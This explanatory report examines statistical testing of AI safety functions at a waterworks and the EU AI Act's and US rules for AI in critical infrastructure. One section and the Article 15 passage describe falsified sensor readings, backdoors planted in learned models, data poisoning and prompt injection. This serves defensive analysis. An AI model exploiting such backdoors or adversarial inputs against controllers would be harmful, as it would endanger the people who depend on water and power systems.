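Without a specification, an owner may hope to prove a model safe by testing it. Suppose that a function fails with probability *p* each time the plant needs it, and that the demands are independent. The chance of *n* demands in a row without a failure is

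(1 − p)ⁿ.

To show with 95% confidence that the function fails less than once in 1,000 demands, the test has to be long enough that a function with exactly that failure rate would pass no more than 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the rounded figure of 3,000 demands without a failure, and 4,600 for 99% confidence. Testing that stops after 300 such demands supports the same claim with only 26% confidence.

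The standard's own table, in an advisory annex to IEC 61508, is stricter. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces it. In the table, 3,000 demands correspond to SIL 2, and a claim of SIL 3 would take 30,000. One failure in 1,000 is also where SIL 3 begins, so the evidence apparently has to meet the strict end of each grade.

At the waterworks, engineers would need to test the fixed limit that stops an overdose. If the dose approaches the limit once a month, it would take 250 years to observe 3,000 real demands. Engineers would have to create the demands on a test rig instead, which at ten minutes each would take three weeks of nonstop testing.

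A test of the dosing model would cover 3,000 decisions in less than 11 days, but these would amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent demands, because the water at 10:05 is almost the same as the water at 10:00. Eleven days in April would also include no summer heat or autumn leaves. Ladkin requires the inputs in future use to have exactly the same distribution as those in the test. Somebody must also have detected every failure, because an underdose that no one measured would count as a success.

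The count also starts again whenever the model changes. Daniels and Tudor point out that the result holds only for the tested version, on the same hardware and in the same use, unless engineers can justify carrying the earlier evidence over. Retraining creates a new version. Adding a new pump or a second source of water also restarts the count, because it changes the model's inputs. A model retrained daily would have to face a demand every 29 seconds to reach 3,000 before it was replaced.

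Engineers disagree about whether such statistics suit software. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that can't handle February 29. If it started on March 1, 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of February 28, 2020. The usual calculation would then put its failure rate below one in about 11,700 hours, with 95% confidence, but the program would fail the next day. Standards also differ. IEC 61508 accepts statistical evidence for software, while the aviation standard DO-178C offers no guidance on such methods because its writers lacked confidence in the results.

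Ladkin accepts the statistics under strict conditions, and thinks protective functions often meet those conditions if they return to the same starting state after each demand. The fixed dose limit could be such a function. The learned model fits much less well, because its inputs change with the weather and the seasons. So even on this more favourable view, an owner would do better to rely on the fixed limit than to try to prove the model safe.

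### When an attacker chooses the inputs

All of this assumes that inputs arrive as they do in normal operation. The failure rate in a test is really a weighted sum over all possible inputs *x*:

failure rate = sum of (how often *x* occurs) × (1 if the function fails on *x*, otherwise 0).

Testing estimates the sum for the ordinary frequencies, and an attacker can change those frequencies.

Suppose that exactly one combination of readings in a million makes the dosing model choose the highest dose when it shouldn't, and that all the combinations are equally common. The model will pass a test of 3,000 independent demands with probability

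0.999999³⁰⁰⁰ = 99.7%.

An attacker who knows the bad combination and can falsify the readings will send it every time. The model then fails on every demand instead of one in a million, although it hasn't changed and the test was done properly. A longer test makes engineers more likely to find the combination first, but even a test of three million demands would miss it about 5% of the time, and there may be other bad combinations.

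Ladkin makes a similar point about maintenance modes, which a particular combination of inputs can switch on. A malicious insider who knows the combination could keep a program from doing its job almost continuously. Attackers can also plant such a combination as a backdoor in the learned model.

The attacker still has to find the combination and control enough of the readings, which may take a lot of work. A fixed dose limit with its own flow meter would also still apply, whatever readings the model receives. That protection comes from the separate meter and the network permissions, not from the 3,000 demands.

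### Voluntary, costly and slow

The agencies state that their joint guidance imposes no requirements of its own, so owners can ignore it, but they can also turn much of the advice into contract terms. The agencies suggest requiring suppliers to explain the AI in their products, report signs that it gives bad advice and let the operator switch it off. Owners should also ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. A small town may not have the bargaining power to get these terms alone, though several towns buying together might.

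Cost is a more serious problem for small utilities. CISA concedes that separate systems for testing updates and some tools for listing OT equipment may cost too much. The joint guidance reads more like advice for a large company with its own AI and security teams. Its named contributors are BP and five technology companies, and unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations also contributed.

A small utility has little to gain from using AI for chlorine dosing. The example waterworks uses about 630 kilograms of chlorine a year. If chlorine costs $5 a kilogram and AI saves 10%, the utility saves about $315 a year, which wouldn't pay for the test equipment. The price is invented, but even a tenfold error wouldn't change the conclusion much. More even water quality could also be worth something, though a fixed rule may provide most of it. The guidance allows a utility to decide against AI,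 since owners are supposed to consider established methods first.

That reply works only if the utility can choose whether to use AI. Some OT devices now come with AI built in, so a town that replaces an old pump controller may get a learned model it didn't ask for. The right to switch the AI off matters most for owners in that position.

The standards are also slow to develop. TR 5469 came out in January 2024, and its successor, TS 22440, was still a draft two and a half years later, while AI models changed several times over. IEC 61508 already covers an ordinary safety function around an AI controller, so owners can add one without waiting for TS 22440. But they need TS 22440, or something like it, to put AI inside the safety function itself.

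If AI turns out to prevent accidents that fixed rules miss, waiting to use it could allow some of those accidents to happen. Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, expects that an engineer who used AI for safety today would have to defend the decision after an accident, and that one day an engineer may have to defend not using it. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the German sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, also criticizes people who put data into a system and cheer when it behaves well. For chlorine dosing, a cautious way to get some of the benefit early would be to have the AI warn an operator about unusual water while the fixed limit continues to control the pump.

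## The EU AI Act's rules for safety components, and the US approach

The agencies' joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) is voluntary, but from December 2027 the EU will require some of the same precautions. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and, among those it allows, puts the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including some that protect critical infrastructure. The US has no equivalent law. Its federal rules on AI bind government agencies, its rules for power and water mostly predate the current interest in AI, and the best-known state laws regulate companies that develop the largest AI models.

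### What counts as a safety component

AI can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. First, it is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, that EU safety law covers and an outside body has to assess. Second, it can be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Point 2 of that list covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

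The EU changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new text of Article 3. In short,

safety component = protective purpose OR dangerous failure.

A component has a protective purpose if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Its failure counts as dangerous if it would endanger their health and safety. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, user assistance or automation. Under the next paragraph, this exclusion does not apply if the AI's failure would endanger health and safety.

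That exception doesn't mention property, although the definition does. So an AI system that saves energy and could wreck a pump, but couldn't hurt anyone, seems to meet both the definition and the exception.

Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that safety components of infrastructure directly protect it but are "not necessary in order for the system to function", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm control in cloud computing centres. Components used only for cybersecurity don't count. On this description, an AI alarm added to a waterworks is a safety component, but AI that runs the waterworks may not be, because the works can't run without it. The Act's definition could still cover that AI, since its failure may be dangerous, and a recital can't override an article.

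The European Commission, the EU's executive, reads the infrastructure entry narrowly. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limits the entry to AI whose user a member state has formally identified as a critical entity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that the same AI is out of scope when anyone else uses it. The small waterworks whose AI adjusts its chlorine dose would probably be exempt, although an overdose would harm its customers just as much.

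### What high-risk status requires

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set out the requirements in full, and AIOTI's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* (2025), a submission from an industry association, summarises them. The provider, the company that develops the AI or sells it under its own name, must meet most of them.

The provider must identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and keep doing so for as long as the AI is in use. The training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. For the chlorine model, that would mean including data from storms and summer heat. The AI must log events automatically, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, must keep the logs for at least six months, which would be an improvement on many existing controllers.

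Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee, override and stop the AI, and the provider must help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. The law can require providers to design for this problem, although it can't ensure that an operator who reviews 200 proposals a day examines each one carefully.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against attacks such as data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data, and adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model err. The false sensor readings that researchers fed to learned controllers are adversarial inputs, and the article's wording seems broad enough to include prompt injection. The article doesn't specify how much protection is enough.

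For AI used in infrastructure, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to inspect the AI before sale. National authorities can check compliance later, and fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rules also apply to providers outside the EU that sell there.

### The dates after the digital omnibus

These duties were due to apply to infrastructure from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes known as the digital omnibus. The resulting regulation came into force on July 27, 2026, and moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

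Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that one such standard, on quality management, had come out that month and that the rest were still in development.

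AI already in use before December 2027 stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. Retraining an old controller on new data might not count as a significant change, but adding new sensors and valves probably would. If the AI is intended for public authorities, they and the provider have until August 2, 2030 to comply. Many European waterworks are municipal, so the reach of this deadline will depend on whether a town-owned company counts as a public authority.

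The Commission's guidelines are also unfinished. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, before the EU adopted the new definition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) page gave July 23 as the end of the consultation, and *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the target for adoption. Even the final version won't be binding. According to the general part of the draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

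### Five systems, classified

The answers in this table assume that a designated critical entity, such as a large utility or data-centre operator, buys each system new in 2028.

| System | Likely class | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Learned cooling controller | Not high-risk | No backup, and a failure that could hurt people |
| Anomaly detector | High-risk if it warns of physical danger | A purpose limited to cybersecurity |
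| Operator's chat assistant | Not high-risk if it only answers questions | Permission to change equipment |
| Fire-detection camera | High-risk if it triggers the alarm | Other detectors that would raise the alarm anyway |
| Face-recognition door | Not high-risk | Cameras that identify people who are just walking past |

**The cooling controller.** BCOOLER and Google's system were built to save energy, which is performance optimisation. Osborne Clarke's *How should data centre operators manage artificial intelligence compliance risk*, written before the definition changed, suggested that AI controlling a data centre's temperature might be high-risk. Under the new definition, whether it is high-risk depends mainly on what a failure would do. Under the draft guidelines, providers should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, and both systems could fall back on conventional rules.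 If the backup also failed, the likely damage would be to servers, and it is unclear whether danger to property alone is enough to make a system high-risk.

Whether an AI system is high-risk under point 2 of Annex III depends on the industry as well as the danger. Chemical production isn't on the list, so the AI that runs the distillation column at Yokkaichi would be outside point 2 if the plant were in Europe. The draft also leaves out oil refining but includes the treatment of natural gas. AI like Yokogawa's at the Fadhili gas plant could therefore be high-risk in Europe, while the same AI at a refinery like Petro Rabigh would not be high-risk under this entry. It might still be high-risk through the product route, for example as a safety component of pressure equipment.

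The Commission's draft lists six safety functions, one of which is monitoring for situations that may directly lead to physical harm. An anomaly detector that warns of an overflowing tank or falling water pressure fits this function well. In the Commission's examples from the electricity grid, however, only some detectors are high-risk. A detector of abnormal data is high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns. A detector that warns the control centre of a coming outage is not, because it is only one precaution among several. A detector that flags anomalies for an operator to check is not high-risk either, although the draft says elsewhere that human involvement does not affect the class.

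The cybersecurity exclusion makes classification harder. The detectors tested on the Singapore water plant look for attacks in the physical readings, so they may also detect a failing pump. A program sold only to detect intruders is probably exempt, but one also advertised as a warning of dangerous water levels probably isn't. Because the class depends on the purpose the supplier declares, suppliers have a reason to claim fewer uses for their products.

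A chat assistant that answers questions about a manual provides user assistance, and the draft puts an assistant that gives grid operators recommendations outside the high-risk class. Oddly, it classes as high-risk a translation tool that lets a traffic control centre talk to drivers. An assistant that can write setpoints is different, because its failure could endanger people. Adding an approval step would not by itself take it out of the high-risk class, nor would splitting the work among several agents, since the draft treats linked agents with a common high-risk purpose as one system. The hardest case is an assistant that only proposes changes, but whose proposals an operator nearly always accepts.

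A utility that connects a general-purpose chatbot to its pumps may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties. The chatbot's developer would normally have to cooperate and hand over technical documentation, but the amended Article 25 exempts it if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. If the developer says this in its terms of use, the utility could be responsible for a model it can't inspect.

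**A fire-detection camera** is the clearest case of a high-risk system when it triggers the alarm in a cloud computing centre, because this is close to the Act's example. If the camera only shows a guard a picture, while approved smoke detectors control the alarm, a supplier could argue that those detectors are the backup. The same camera would probably not be high-risk in an ordinary office building or hotel, so the strictest rules may apply where it mostly protects servers. Offices and hotels aren't on the infrastructure list, and the EU regulates fire detectors as construction products, which the Act's product list leaves out.

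Annex III covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from their bodies or behaviour without their active involvement. Someone who steps up to a reader is actively involved. The draft gives the example of a power plant whose entrance camera compares each face with a database of authorised people, and says this isn't remote identification. A ceiling camera that identifies everyone in the lobby would count as remote identification.

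The door might still count as a safety component under the infrastructure entry. The draft guidelines include AI cameras that protect the perimeter of electricity sites, and a locked entrance serves much the same purpose. But the draft also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage by third parties, which is what most perimeter cameras are for. The final guidelines would need to resolve this conflict. A reader that also controlled the exit would be more likely to count, because its failure could trap people in a fire.

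### Who is bound in the United States

The nearest American counterpart is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies to AI that federal agencies use. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it is used for safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, such as dams, power grids and fire safety systems. Agencies had a year to test such AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight and a fail-safe. They must stop using AI that doesn't comply, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

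The US rules therefore cover AI that opens the gates of a federal dam, but not the same AI at a city's dam. A fire-detection system in a federal office may be subject to stricter rules than one in a private European office. The US rules affect suppliers only through the terms agencies require in their contracts.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes binding security standards for the power sector, and a federal regulator approves them. They apply to the high-voltage grid and large power stations, and mostly not to local distribution. They protect computers whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. AI on such a computer would be subject to the rules on access and software changes, but no rule covers the quality of the model's decisions. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

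Water systems have much weaker rules. A 2018 law requires those that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to automated equipment, and to certify to the EPA every five years that they have done so. It doesn't require particular protections, and most of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems are too small to be covered. In March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water associations sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October.

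State laws on frontier AI focus on the most powerful general-purpose models rather than on where AI is used. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a water or power system could qualify, although the definition doesn't mention infrastructure specifically. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, named cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach to SB 53.

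These laws apply to a model's developer, not to a utility that installs it. Their threshold for harm is also high, and the Monterrey intrusion would have fallen far below it. If a person closely directed a model's attack on a waterworks, the attack might fall outside the cyberattack category, however many people were hurt.

Montana comes closer to the European approach. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires anyone who lets certain AI systems control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk-management policy. The act sets no technical requirements like those in Article 15.

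These rules would cover the chlorine model unevenly. In a European village or a small American town, probably none of them would require anyone to test it. At a designated European utility, it would very likely be classed as high-risk from December 2027. A large American city would have to consider its automated equipment in a risk assessment every five years, and Montana would also require a policy if the model met the state's definition.

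### The case for binding duties and the case against

The best argument for binding duties is that the people at risk can't protect themselves. Households can't switch water suppliers if theirs uses a badly tested dosing model, and hotel guests don't know what controls the fire doors. Owners save money by testing less, but much of the resulting harm falls on other people. Voluntary advice also has a poor record here, since many controllers are still exposed.

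A law can also give small buyers terms they couldn't negotiate. According to the draft guidelines, a critical entity doesn't have to disclose its status to suppliers. Suppliers that can't tell which customers are designated as critical may build every copy to the high-risk standard, so a village could benefit from rules that don't bind it.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk AI, and that the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and allowed more time. EU lawmakers conceded part of this in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), writing that late standards and national preparations made the burden "heavier than expected" and that the old definition risked classing too many systems as high-risk.

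The cost depends on how many customers share it. Suppose that compliance costs a supplier €200,000 for each product. Spread over 400 utilities, that is

200,000 ÷ 400 = €500 each,

but a controller trained for one plant, like the one at Yokkaichi, would bear the whole €200,000. Even €500 is more than the example waterworks would save in a year by letting AI choose its chlorine dose. Some owners would sensibly keep a fixed rule instead, but others might give up an AI alarm that would have prevented an accident.

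Delay and exemptions also discourage upgrades. An owner who installs a controller in November 2027 can avoid the duties by never changing its design much, even if a better version comes out. Another complaint is duplicate rules, which the omnibus did reduce. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that machine makers should no longer need a separate AI Act assessment for an AI safety component. Products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a security law for digital products, can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

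The case for binding duties seems stronger for AI whose failure could hurt people outside the plant, and weak for AI that only saves energy and has a reliable backup. The draft guidelines partly reflect this by taking backups into account, which gives owners a reason to install one. But they don't specify how reliable the backup must be or require it to use its own sensor, so an alarm that shares the AI's faulty sensor could qualify.
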